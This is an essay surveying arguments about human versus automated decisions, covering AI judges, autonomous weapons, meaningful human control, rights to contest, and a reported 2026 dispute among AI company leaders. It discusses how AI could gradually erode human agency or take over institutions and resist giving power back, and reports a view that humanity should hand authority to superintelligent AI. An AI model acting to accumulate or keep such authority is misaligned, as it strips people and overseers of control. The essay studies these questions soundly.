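Even if a program applied the law for the right reasons, as an old-fashioned expert system with readable rules might, Tasioulas thinks it would lack answerability. A human judge commits herself to following the law in general and to her particular ruling as what the law requires. She could have refused either commitment, so a litigant can reasonably hold her to both. Tasioulas thinks people value this answerability even when they lose and believe the judge was wrong, which would help explain why some insist on a court hearing with little hope of winning.

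People also design the software and choose to use it, and they can answer for those choices. Tasioulas agrees, but he thinks their responsibility is of a different kind from a judge's. The designers answer to everyone the system affects, often for decisions they didn't foresee, while a judge answers to one defendant for one decision.

He calls the third value reciprocity. Citizens use the law to guide what they do, officials use the same law to guide how they respond, and each side can expect this of the other. At a trial, the defendant argues that she kept to the law, and the judge replies with reasons of his own. Juries extend this exchange to ordinary citizens. A machine that can't commit itself to the law can't take part in the exchange in the same way.

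Real judges often fall short of all this, and some of their explanations are rationalisations too. Tasioulas replies that a human judge could at least live up to these ideals, so it makes sense to hope that she will. But that hope is little comfort to someone whose judge does not live up to them.

His main concession is that these arguments don't rule out every AI judge. The values he describes have to be weighed against consistency, cost and speed, and he notes that India has a backlog of 30 million court cases and Brazil one of 100 million. He expects the answer to depend on the area of law, the values at stake and the resources available. Machines might assist judges in some places and replace them in others.

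### Equity and mercy

Tasioulas deliberately leaves out two common reasons for wanting a human judge, equity and mercy. Equity means departing from a rule when applying it would cause an injustice that its makers didn't anticipate, and mercy means being lenient out of compassion. People fear that AI would be capable of neither, and Lord Sales, a judge of the UK Supreme Court, has described a widespread perception of it as an "infernal machine".

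Suppose the benefits office must refuse anyone who misses two medical assessments, and Dunn missed both because she was in hospital. An official who could make exceptions on grounds of equity would excuse her. If Dunn had no excuse but was plainly desperate, the official could still show mercy.

Not everyone wants officials to have these powers. Kant called equity "a mute divinity that must not be heard", and thought that pardoning criminals was, with narrow exceptions, the greatest injustice. Kahneman and his co-authors worry that discretion brings noise, meaning unwanted variation between decisions. Tasioulas, who has defended equity and mercy elsewhere, replies that it does so only when officials fail to follow the good reasons for making exceptions. For example, an office that excused everyone in hospital would be consistent. Mercy can also be part of the rules, as when a sentencing guideline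 counts repentance in an offender's favour.

This reply defends equity but weakens it as an argument for human judges. If good reasons determine the exceptions, a capable machine might learn to recognise those reasons too. Mercy is harder to delegate to a machine, because it is doubtful that something without compassion can show mercy, even if it gives the lighter sentence. But that objection is about the attitude behind the sentence, which is Susienka's subject.

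### Killing without understanding

The argument is starkest when the decision is whether to kill. Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked whether it is inherently wrong to let a machine decide whom to kill, even if such weapons could obey the laws of war and would save lives on average. He also pointed out that robots, unlike some soldiers, would not act out of panic or revenge, or commit rape.

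Heyns argues in the report that a human being must decide to use lethal force and, in doing so, take responsibility for each death. A machine can't do this, because "machines lack morality and mortality". If nobody has faced what it means to end a person's life, the killing treats that person as a thing, and Heyns repeats a comparison with exterminating vermin. He applies this argument to enemy fighters as well as civilians, so it would be an objection even to a weapon that never hit the wrong target.

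*Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (Orwat, 2024) describes a similar idea in German constitutional law, the "object formula", under which the state violates dignity if it makes a human being a mere object of its action. Human Rights Watch puts more stress on understanding, and argues that autonomous weapons could neither understand nor respect the value of a life because they are not alive.

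Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, separates the question of whether machines can target properly from whether they should. He concludes that fully autonomous weapons violate the rights to life and dignity even if they could save many lives. He would allow weapons with some autonomy if people keep meaningful control over the use of force.

Asaro (2012) reaches a similar conclusion in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. He argues that a commander can delegate the authority to kill only to another responsible human being, and must still oversee that person. Because a machine isn't responsible for anything, Asaro thinks a person must judge whether lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case".

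Asaro doubts that machines could apply the laws of war well. To decide whether a civilian has joined the fighting, for example, a soldier has to interpret what the civilian is doing, what harm it will cause and which side it is meant to help. But Asaro's case doesn't depend on that doubt, because he says no level of performance would be good enough. If a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, he would have it advise the soldier.

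He too thinks adding a person isn't always enough. A poorly trained operator who watches a stream of targets on a screen and presses a button to approve each one may, he says, be "no better than an automaton". The operator needs training, information and time to think, and has to be accountable for the result.

Some writers who share the worry about autonomous weapons doubt that dignity is a sufficient argument against them. Sharkey (2018) considers the concept too ambiguous to rely on alone. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes asking whether a machine acts as a responsible combatant would, a test it could in principle pass.

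### Attitude, relationship and understanding

These writers all want people to make certain decisions, but for different reasons. Susienka is mainly concerned with attitude, and argues that somebody has to take the person affected seriously and take responsibility for the decision. Tasioulas values a relationship in which the judge and the litigant answer to each other under the same law. Heyns and Human Rights Watch argue that the decider must be able to understand what it is to take a life. Asaro adds that only a responsible human can hold the authority to take a life.

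| What the decision needs | Decisions covered | May a machine advise? | Can other benefits outweigh it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right attitude | Grave decisions, especially about liberty and health | Yes, if a person makes the judgement her own | Sometimes |
| The right relationship | Court rulings, and perhaps other decisions under public rules | Yes, and in some areas it might decide | Yes |
| Understanding of what it is to kill | Uses of lethal force | Yes, if a person has the time and information to decide | No |

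The claims differ widely when applied to war. A soldier has no duty of care towards the enemy he shoots and doesn't give him reasons first, so Tasioulas's account of judging barely applies to the killing. The claim about understanding applies directly, but it is harder to use in a benefits office. A young official who has never been ill or short of money may have little idea what a refusal will do to Dunn. If he is still allowed to decide her benefits claim, the capacity to understand must be what matters, whether or not he uses it.

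Changes in machines would also weaken some of these claims more than others. If a machine really understood death, one objection to letting it kill would no longer apply. But Susienka argues that even a machine able to bear moral weight would lack the obligations people have to one another, so she would still question handing decisions over to it.

Asaro thinks similar arguments might apply to decisions that deny other human rights, such as deportation, eviction and the denial of healthcare. He also rejects automated justice in principle, however well it performs. His position would extend the ban far beyond the battlefield, to areas where Susienka and Tasioulas are willing to weigh what people lose against what they gain.

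Dunn's official could use a score and still satisfy all of these writers if she looked at the case and reached her own judgement. Susienka would not be satisfied by a person who signed two hundred refusals an hour, or by one who only watched them scroll past.

### A new human right

Some laws already include a right to a human decision. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* traces this right to a 1978 French law, which banned basing certain decisions about people's conduct solely on automated profiling. The European Union later adopted a version, now in Article 22 of its data protection regulation. A 2021 Chinese law lets people reject some fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, and an African Union treaty with a similar right came into force in 2023.

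A human right to a human decision would go further than these laws. Everyone would have it, nobody could lose it, and states would have to protect people against companies that violated it. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) finds that lawmakers have usually justified new human rights by making moral claims, analysing a problem that the right would address, and pointing to broad political support. He finds that the right to a human decision fits this pattern fairly well, except that its supporters have tended not to claim broad political support. He expects this to change as more countries adopt the right, and concludes that the right is well on its way to recognition.

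Shany describes his analysis as mostly descriptive, so it is better evidence that the right to a decision by a person is gaining acceptance than that people ought to have it. Lawmakers who support the right worry about discrimination and arbitrary decisions, which a good enough machine might avoid. They also worry that algorithms lack empathy and replace people with their "data shadows", and greater accuracy wouldn't resolve those concerns.

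The content of the right is also unsettled. Laws differ on which decisions it covers, how much a person has to do, and whether it bans automated decisions, lets people opt out of them or only allows an appeal. If it only allows an appeal, software could still refuse Dunn's claim, and she would reach a person only by appealing. By Susienka's standard, that person would then have to consider the claim personally and be willing to tell Dunn that the answer was their own.

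## The case for meaningful human control

Asaro wants a person to judge every use of lethal force, and Susienka wants someone to make each grave decision her own. Defenders of meaningful human control ask for less. They would let a machine act in grave matters, even with nobody watching, if people keep the right kind of control over it, but that kind is hard to specify.

### Where the phrase came from

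In March 2013 a British defence minister promised the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, Ministry of Defence officials had written that it would take only "a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be legal. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, takes this mismatch as a starting point and calls for a legal duty to keep "meaningful human control" over each individual attack. According to *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Article 36 coined the phrase.

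The group Article 36 wanted the people planning an attack to know the target area, why the system had proposed a target, and what the weapon would do there. A person would have to take a positive action to start the attack, and those responsible would have to answer for the outcome. The group thought that setting a few limits on a weapon's mission, which somebody always does, was clearly not enough for meaningful human control.

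Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, admit that "meaningful" mainly signals that people still have to agree on a definition. Their premise is that someone who presses "fire" whenever a computer tells him to, with no clear idea of what is going on, isn't really in control. So the phrase "a human in the loop" seemed too weak, because it describes a person's place in the process but not what she knows or could change.

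*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop in "human in the loop" back to early drawings of remotely supervised robots, in which sensor readings flow to a controller and instructions flow back. The paper finds no such return path in most decision-making software, and it compares vague assurances about a human in the loop to greenwashing.

Roff and Moyes argue that people have more control when the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, when its users understand their aim and the setting, when someone can act in time, and when people answer for the results. People exercise much of this control before an attack, through design and training, or afterwards, through investigation. Roff and Moyes even allow another machine to step in when events move too fast for a person.

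### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) offers a philosophical theory of such control, based on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of when people are responsible for their own actions. On that account, people are responsible for an action only if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see that somebody in the street needs his help and still be unable to leave the house, so his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed woman's behaviour may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. The paper turns these ideas into two necessary conditions for controlling a machine.

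Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They explain it with an idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick. Suppose you see Roger Federer win match point at Wimbledon on television and conclude that he is the champion. In fact it is raining, and the channel is showing last year's final. Later that day he wins this year's final too. Your belief was true, but you would have held it even if he had lost, so you didn't know it. A drone that tracks whether there are children near a target has to pass a similar test:

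- If children were there, it would register them.
- If no children were there, it would not.

The system must then do what the relevant people's reasons call for, which might mean holding fire. No real system will do this in every possible case, so someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

Tracking rules out software that gets the right answer for the wrong reason, such as the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Its score on past pictures couldn't reveal the problem, because wolves and snow usually appeared together in those pictures.

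Tracing means that at least one person who helps design or use the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do, and understands that others may fairly hold her responsible for its effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver may be unable to control the car when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his decision to drink.

The same person has to understand both what the system can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, and a commander who accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon. Although everyone means well, the weapon is not under meaningful human control. If it kills the wrong people, there may be a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.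 Tracing also requires a person who is able and motivated to prevent the harm beforehand, so naming someone to take the blame is not enough.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each act. An airliner's collision-avoidance system may have to act within a split second, and the pilot's responsibilities include checking before the flight that the cockpit allows him to do his duty. The designers must make that check feasible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore disagree with Asaro. They think a commander could in principle control a weapon without approving each attack. But in 2018 they doubted that any weapon could track what the laws of war require on a chaotic battlefield, or that commanders understood such weapons well enough.

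### The last intensive-care bed

Alder, a hypothetical hospital, has one intensive-care bed left and three patients who need it. A committee of doctors, nurses and former patients has decided that the last bed should go to whoever gains most from it. Software estimates each patient's chance of survival with and without the bed.

| Patient | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Gain |
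|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| Beth | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Colin | 5% | 25% | 20 points |

The policy favours Amir. Software that ranked patients only by their chance of surviving with the bed would choose Beth, who will probably recover without it. If it ranked them only by how much danger they were in, it would choose Colin, who will probably die even with the bed.

Alder meets both conditions, even though its software gives Amir the bed at three in the morning without asking anybody. The software would have chosen Beth if her chance without the bed had dropped to 30 percent, but a change in her address would have made no difference. The head of intensive care knows the software is unreliable for children, so she admits only adults to the ward. She also knows families will expect her to answer for its choices.

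Keeping children off the ward is a form of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly argue that people might keep control of a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists by giving it its own lane.

Birch Hospital has the same policy, but its software learned from old records to put patients with more blood tests first, because doctors used to order more tests for patients they thought intensive care could save. On weekdays its ranking usually matches the policy. But on a Sunday night, when few doctors are around to order tests, Amir has had one test and Beth has had six, so Beth gets the bed.

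Birch fails the tracking condition. It passes the tracing condition, because the supplier's test report explains the shortcut in plain terms, and the head of intensive care, who has accepted responsibility for the system, could have read it. Requiring a doctor to press "confirm" wouldn't have helped Amir if she saw only the ranking.

Cedar Hospital runs the same software as Alder, also on an adult ward, and Amir gets the bed. But the supplier never told Cedar about the problem with children. The supplier's engineers think admissions are the hospital's responsibility. The head of intensive care knows she is responsible for the beds, but believes the software works for everyone. Cedar therefore fails tracing, though no patient is worse off tonight. If the ward starts taking children next month, nobody will both see the danger and feel responsible for acting on it.

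Someone who cares only about accuracy could accept much of the case for meaningful human control, since mistakes are likely at both hospitals, Birch and Cedar. Such control is easier to defend than a right to a human decision because the argument for it doesn't depend on valuing a human decision for its own sake.

But control doesn't guarantee good decisions. A commander might knowingly use a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war because she wants to carry out an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is to blame.

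### Whose reasons?

On a hospital ward, Amir's daughter wants the bed for him, Beth's doctor wants it for Beth, and the managers want to avoid a lawsuit. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't give a general rule for whose reasons the software should track, because they think this depends on the setting. A self-driving car, for instance, should follow the traffic laws and not its owner's own interpretation of them.

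*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) examines several attempts to specify which reasons a system should track. Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that systems should track normative reasons, which are good reasons for acting, and not merely the reasons that happen to move people. A car could then refuse to drive over a neighbour's flower bed when its owner wants revenge. But Kozlovski wonders whether it should also refuse to take a gambling addict to the casino with his child's college fund. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio instead rank reasons by their distance from the action. When a driver's wish to speed up now conflicts with her more distant plan to get home safely, the car follows the plan.

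Kozlovski's own objection is that the reasons, even fully weighed, sometimes don't pick out a best option. This would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on whose reasons count. Suppose Amir is 80 and would have a few more years if he survived. Dee, who is 30, would gain only 20 points from the bed but could live for decades. The committee might conclude that neither has the stronger claim. The claims needn't be exactly equal. If they were, one extra point for Dee should settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. Software that has to produce a ranking will still put one of them first, and that will look like a finding that one claim is stronger.

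Kozlovski leaves the solution to later work. The hospital could have the software pass such cases to a doctor, or the committee could choose a tie-breaker, such as a lottery, for the software to follow. The problem then looks more like a gap in the hospital's policy than a reason to give up on tracking. Still, the philosopher Ruth Chang, whom Kozlovski discusses, thinks that people faced with such a choice can create new reasons by committing to one option. If she is right, a hospital that lets the software settle close calls by default gives up the chance to create those reasons itself.

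### Compliance, dignity and responsibility

Wilson and colleagues cite the philosopher Linda Eggert, who wrote the chapter "Rethinking 'Meaningful Human Control'" in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), for problems of compliance, dignity and responsibility with the popular notion of such control. The benefits that control is meant to bring concern similar matters. According to *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, human control should help prevent unlawful attacks, keep someone legally accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives, bodies and property to moral agents. Tracking and tracing secure some of these benefits better than others.

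Meaningful human control doesn't ensure compliance with the law, since a commander who has it can still order an unlawful attack. A person with the power to intervene may also stop a machine that was about to act lawfully. Defenders can reply that control is only a necessary condition for compliance, and that the law has to forbid bad aims separately.

The objection about dignity is harder to answer. Nobody at Alder thought about Colin in particular before the software passed him over. The committee thought about people in his position, and the head of intensive care can explain the policy to his family, but Susienka would object that nobody appreciated what the decision meant for him. A tired doctor with three minutes to choose might not have done so either, but Colin may still have lost something.

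Responsibility depends largely on how much understanding the tracing condition requires. Kozlovski discusses Herbert, an imaginary personnel manager who rejects a job applicant on the advice of accredited software. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to trust it and no way of seeing how it works. He can't explain the real reason for the rejection, and it would be unfair to blame him for the discrimination.

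Tracing would rule out a great deal of modern AI if it required someone to understand a system's inner logic. But if a rough idea of how the system usually behaves were enough, a hospital could put a Herbert in charge. Kozlovski says the theory leaves the standard vague on purpose, so that it can fit different settings. A sensible standard for Alder lies between full understanding and a rough idea. Its head of intensive care can't explain every estimate, but she knows which patients the estimates fail for and makes sure the software isn't used for them.

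### A ban in disguise

If Article 36's rule for weapons applied to hospitals, Alder would break it, because nobody took a positive action to give Amir the bed. Wood (2026) argues in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* that such a standard is a "ban in disguise". If control requires a person to take part in every attack, no improvement can bring a weapon that selects its own targets under control. The standard would also rule out anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades. The word "disguise" hardly fits Human Rights Watch, which has said openly that only a ban can guarantee control over individual attacks.

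Wood thinks people can control a weapon by setting limits beforehand. A weapon with a range of five miles won't attack a city fifty miles away. If an anti-tank weapon can't tell a tank from a bulldozer, a commander can keep it away from building sites, or use it only at night when the bulldozers are parked. She can also decide which sensors have to agree before it fires. To Wood, it matters most that people write the policy the weapon follows, even if they can't stop it after launch.

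Wood also thinks that tracking is too strict a requirement for control. Suppose you set your office thermostat to 72°F, and a visiting colleague has a medical condition and will fall ill if the room is too cold. You have a moral reason to turn up the heat. The thermostat can't respond to that reason, but you still control the thermostat, and you are at fault if your colleague falls ill. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun, though they are using it with gross negligence.

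This account explains blame well, but it gives less protection to people in the line of fire. People want control over grave decisions partly to prevent harm, so it matters whether the system responds when a reason changes. Wood adds that users must be competent enough to foresee roughly what a system will do, which brings the two accounts closer together. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also let designers shape a limited machine's surroundings so that it never meets cases it can't handle, much as Wood's commander avoids the building site.

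Wood also argues that decision support can leave people with less control than a fully autonomous weapon does. A commander has to think about targets, bystanders and limits before launching an autonomous weapon, whereas an analyst who receives a recommendation may simply defer to it. Wood calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out a person's decision and "will-offloading" if it leads her to stop deciding. On this view, Alder's committee may have more control over the last bed than a doctor who approves every ranking she sees. How often reviewers defer is a factual question, and Wood allows that training and design affect the answer.

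Limits set in advance can also go out of date. Roff and Moyes require a person to start the technology while the information she is acting on is still relevant. A commander's knowledge of a building site might be reliable for one night, while Alder's policy might work for years, until a new disease makes the survival estimates worthless. The case for requiring someone to review a system's instructions gets stronger the longer the system has been running on them.

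### Control in advance

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) considers whether people could use a contract to authorise an autonomous weapon's actions in advance, for operations too fast or too slow for anyone to supervise as they happen. Baum and colleagues now propose a form of advance control for AI agents.

One example is the head of a research group whose agent manages her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies, books meetings and turns down minor requests, dozens of times an hour. If she had to approve each action, there would be little point in having the agent. If she only looked at overall patterns, she could miss something important. For instance, the agent might tell one journalist when a paper is due and give another the names of the people working on it. Each reply is harmless on its own, but together they might give away an unpublished result.

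An agent can therefore handle every message competently and still neglect what the head of the group cares about most, such as confidentiality or the group's reputation. Baum and colleagues call such broad commitments distal reasons, because they are remote from any single action. A human secretary would learn them by working in the office and asking questions. The researchers think an AI agent can't be relied on to do the same, so the head of the group has to spell them out beforehand, alongside the agent's rules, in what they call a normative agenda. She revises it after reading the logs.

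This can fail in four places. She may write a bad agenda, some of it may get lost when it is turned into a form the agent can use, the agent may not comply, or she may miss the problem when she reads the logs. Baum and colleagues hold that she has to answer for the agent's actions even if she wasn't at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. She would owe her colleagues an account of how the result got out, but she would not necessarily be to blame for it.

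Setting limits is harder for an agent than for Wood's anti-tank weapon, which can do only a few things. Wood also explicitly rules out weapons that keep learning after launch. An agent that makes its own plans and uses other software may find a way to do harm that nobody thought to forbid. Baum and colleagues expect people to improve the agenda by trial and error, which is reasonable for email, where most early mistakes do little harm. At Alder, the first recorded error might be the death of a patient who didn't get the bed, so the hospital would need to find most of the software's mistakes by testing it on old cases before letting it decide anything.

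## The case for the power to contest and govern

An office can have meaningful human control over its software while the people it makes decisions about have none. The director of Carol Dunn's benefits office might know exactly what the software does, accept responsibility for it, and set the threshold at 70 percent. Dunn had no say in the threshold, and she may have no way to challenge the decision to refuse her benefits.

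People who prioritize the power to contest and govern want to change both of these things. They care much less about whether an official was watching when the software refused her.

### Before, after and above the loop

The Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) argues in *The Right to a Human Decision* that this right, as it exists in EU data protection law, is no longer fit for purpose. He considers the goals people cite for it, from making decisions accurate to protecting dignity, and concludes that it has failed to achieve any of them. He thinks the law should foster human agency rather than protect human decisions as such, and do so by involving people "before, after, and above the loop".

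His team had already worked out how this could apply to software that hires, manages and fires workers. Melbourne Law School's *Regulating Algorithms at Work* (2023) summarises the plan. Before the loop, workers have rights to information and consultation; after it, they can get a meaningful review of a decision; above it, someone assesses the system's impact. The team also wanted to ban fully automated dismissals, so one can reject a general right to a human decision and still reserve a few decisions for people. The EU has since adopted several parts of the plan in its law on gig work, which covers 43 million workers, according to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*.

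In Dunn's case, disability groups could see the proposed threshold and argue against it before the office used it. Dunn could appeal to someone with the power to pay her. Somebody would also check whether the software refuses people with back injuries more often than it should.

Also putting a person at every step creates a staffing problem. In *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, Clyde (2021) points out that an office with enough reviewers to justify every decision as their own would not need automation, while an office with fewer gives its reviewers responsibility without power.

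Adams-Prassl's conclusion is weakest on dignity. Susienka would say that a consultation two years ago doesn't give Dunn someone who appreciates what the refusal means for her. Adams-Prassl's proposal also keeps part of what he criticises, since *The right to human decision* (2026) counts contesting a machine's decision before a human reviewer as one form of that right.

### A right to contest

US proposals for regulating AI mostly concern whole systems. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for adding an individual right to contest a decision. They model it on due process, the principle that the government must follow fair procedures before it takes away someone's life, liberty or property.

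The US Supreme Court set out a procedure for contesting a decision in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), after New York City ended John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing. The city had to tell people why it meant to stop their payments and let them answer the evidence in person. Someone impartial then had to decide based on that evidence and give reasons. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* adds that the opportunity to object has to suit the capacities and circumstances of the people who need it.

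A letter telling Dunn that she scored 50 would fall well short of this. She needs to know which facts produced the score and be able to check them, in case the software read another woman's scan. She also needs a reviewer who can do more than run the same program again. And she may want to argue that the threshold is too high, or that the office shouldn't use the software at all, which she couldn't do in an appeal limited to correcting her data.

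Kaminski and Urban compare ways of designing the right to contest a decision. A legislature can set precise rules, such as a deadline in days, or a loose standard, such as a "reasonable" time. It can guarantee only a procedure, or add substantive rights that help determine who should win. The US Fair Credit Billing Act, one of their examples, sets out how a card company must handle a disputed charge and lets the customer withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The EU's right to contest automated decisions is much vaguer, and in 2021 Kaminski and Urban found that regulators had given no meaningful guidance on what it required.

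Precise rules would help Dunn because she could tell when the office had broken them. But the office could follow every step and still refuse her if the law didn't define what made a refusal wrong.

### Making the agency prove its case

By the time Dunn appeals, the office has already chosen its software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) wants the public to have a say earlier. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and found that they assumed people could oversee algorithms, although most research suggests they can't do it reliably. He also argues that oversight gives agencies someone to blame. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the software was wrong 96 percent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigators.

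Green proposes that an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the algorithm was, and he thinks police facial recognition should be one of them. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
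|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides most or all cases | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows that it helps |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, using the algorithm only where research shows that it helps | People decide alone |

An algorithm is trustworthy in Green's sense if outsiders can inspect it and tests show that it predicts accurately and fairly. The tests have to use an outcome that someone can measure properly, and the algorithm has to meet a higher standard when more is at stake. In Dunn's claim, estimating whether she can work next year is mostly prediction, but deciding whether to excuse her for missing two assessments while she was in hospital takes discretion. The office might let software make the estimate and have an official decide whether to excuse her.

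If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it also has to show that they can. Green suggests running experiments with members of the public, then with the officials who would do the job, and then continuing to monitor how often those officials override the algorithm and in whose favour. He would assume oversight doesn't work until the agency produces evidence that it does.

The agency would then publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments must describe what they want to use and why, and the council votes after a public meeting.

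Reviews take time, and the delay leads to more mistakes if the software is more accurate than the officials. At the earlier error rates of 12 percent for officials and 8 percent for the software, an office with 10,000 claims a year would make 400 extra mistakes during a year-long review. Green argues that an agency can change its old process while it waits. Without the review, the office might also never find out whether the software's error rate was 8 percent or 15.

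Public approval is also weak because most voters will never claim a disability benefit, so a council could approve software that is harsh on the few who do. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* therefore calls for treating the groups a system affects as rights holders, including a right to contest the system collectively.

### Many small delegations

The public could approve every system after a careful review and still lose control of its institutions. Moon and Boudreaux, of the American research organisation RAND, propose a way to measure such a loss in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (2026). They draw on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions.

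Their model concerns decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and minimal if losing any member would end that power. Suppose a panel of five officials sets the rules governing Dunn's benefit by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions.

AI could reduce the power of the people on this panel in several ways. For example, the office might automate some of the panel's decisions and cut the panel to three members, so two people could settle the rest. Moon and Boudreaux call the loss of human seats disenfranchisement.

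Or the office might give seats to AI systems. If they hold two of the five seats, only one of the ten possible three-vote majorities consists entirely of people. If they hold three, the people can't pass anything without an AI system's vote.

Agenda control is harder to notice. All five officials keep their votes, but software picks which two of the staff's twenty proposals they vote on. Clyde describes something similar on social networks, where software flags posts as suspicious and chooses which of those a human moderator sees.

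Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. At the extreme, a single minimal coalition settles every choice. That could also be true of a country run by a military junta, so it matters who is in the coalition as well as how few coalitions there are.

Boudreaux explains in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that each decision to delegate might make perfect sense on its own, even though thousands or millions of them together leave no human really deciding anything. Dunn's office could begin by letting software score claims. Later it might let software choose which appeals deserve a hearing, and then summarise public comments on next year's threshold. The office would then have automated much of the public's power to object to the scoring.

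Boudreaux gives several reasons why people might be unable to take power back from AI systems. The systems might not give it up, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex.

The model offers a way to measure erosion but doesn't show that it is happening, and some of the warning signs are ambiguous. Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override AI recommendations, but overrides might become rarer because people have stopped checking or because the recommendations have improved. The pair's advice that organisations check whether they could go back to human decisions suggests a more direct test. Dunn's office could have officials decide a random sample of claims each month without seeing the software's scores.

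### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about how much authority to hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more intelligent than people. Their reasoning extends the argument that whoever decides more accurately should make the decision. They argue that once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to hand over control starts to look irrational or even unethical.

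Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, and neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Anthropic told Mills that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often argued for human control, and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender free will to AI. Amodei compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, saying that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Axios, which published Mills's report, stood by it.

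Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He said in Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026) that more automation of such tasks is "clearly desirable in many cases" and will save many lives, though he would slow or stop some uses. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

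The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks. In February he had said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. That fits his distinction if he had tasks like driving in mind, and he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. One of his 2024 essays describes a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps based on human values. This fits his distinction less easily, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing.

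Dunn's benefit shows why the line is hard to draw. Deciding whether one woman can hold a desk job looks like a task, but using software to settle every claim in the country, with a threshold that no legislator chose, sets social policy. Amodei's distinction seems more useful for asking who can set and change the rules than for listing jobs that AI may do.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) holds that a democracy can't outsource setting the agenda, forming a common will or making the final choice without undermining what makes these activities worthwhile. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) objects that the public never got such a choice about AI, because nobody voted for companies to build machines that replace people.

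### Who appeals

A right to contest does little for people who don't use it. Suppose an office's software wrongly refuses 600 people, one in ten of them appeals, and 80 percent of those appeals succeed. The office corrects 48 refusals and leaves 552 in place. Australia's Robodebt scheme kept raising unlawful welfare debts for years, even though some people challenged theirs and won.

Those who give up may also be the ones with the most to lose. Dunn is in pain and short of money, and to appeal, she has to read technical documents, find a doctor who will write a letter, and wait. Someone with a milder injury and a brother who is a lawyer has a better chance.

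One reply is to make each successful appeal help more people. If Dunn shows that the software misreads scans from a certain clinic, the office could reopen every claim that relied on that clinic's scans. A charity or union could also bring the challenge for her. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) has published a proposal to give information to workers' representatives as well as to individual workers, because technical data would overwhelm one person but a group can build up expertise. When someone questions a refusal, the law could also require the office to prove that it was right.

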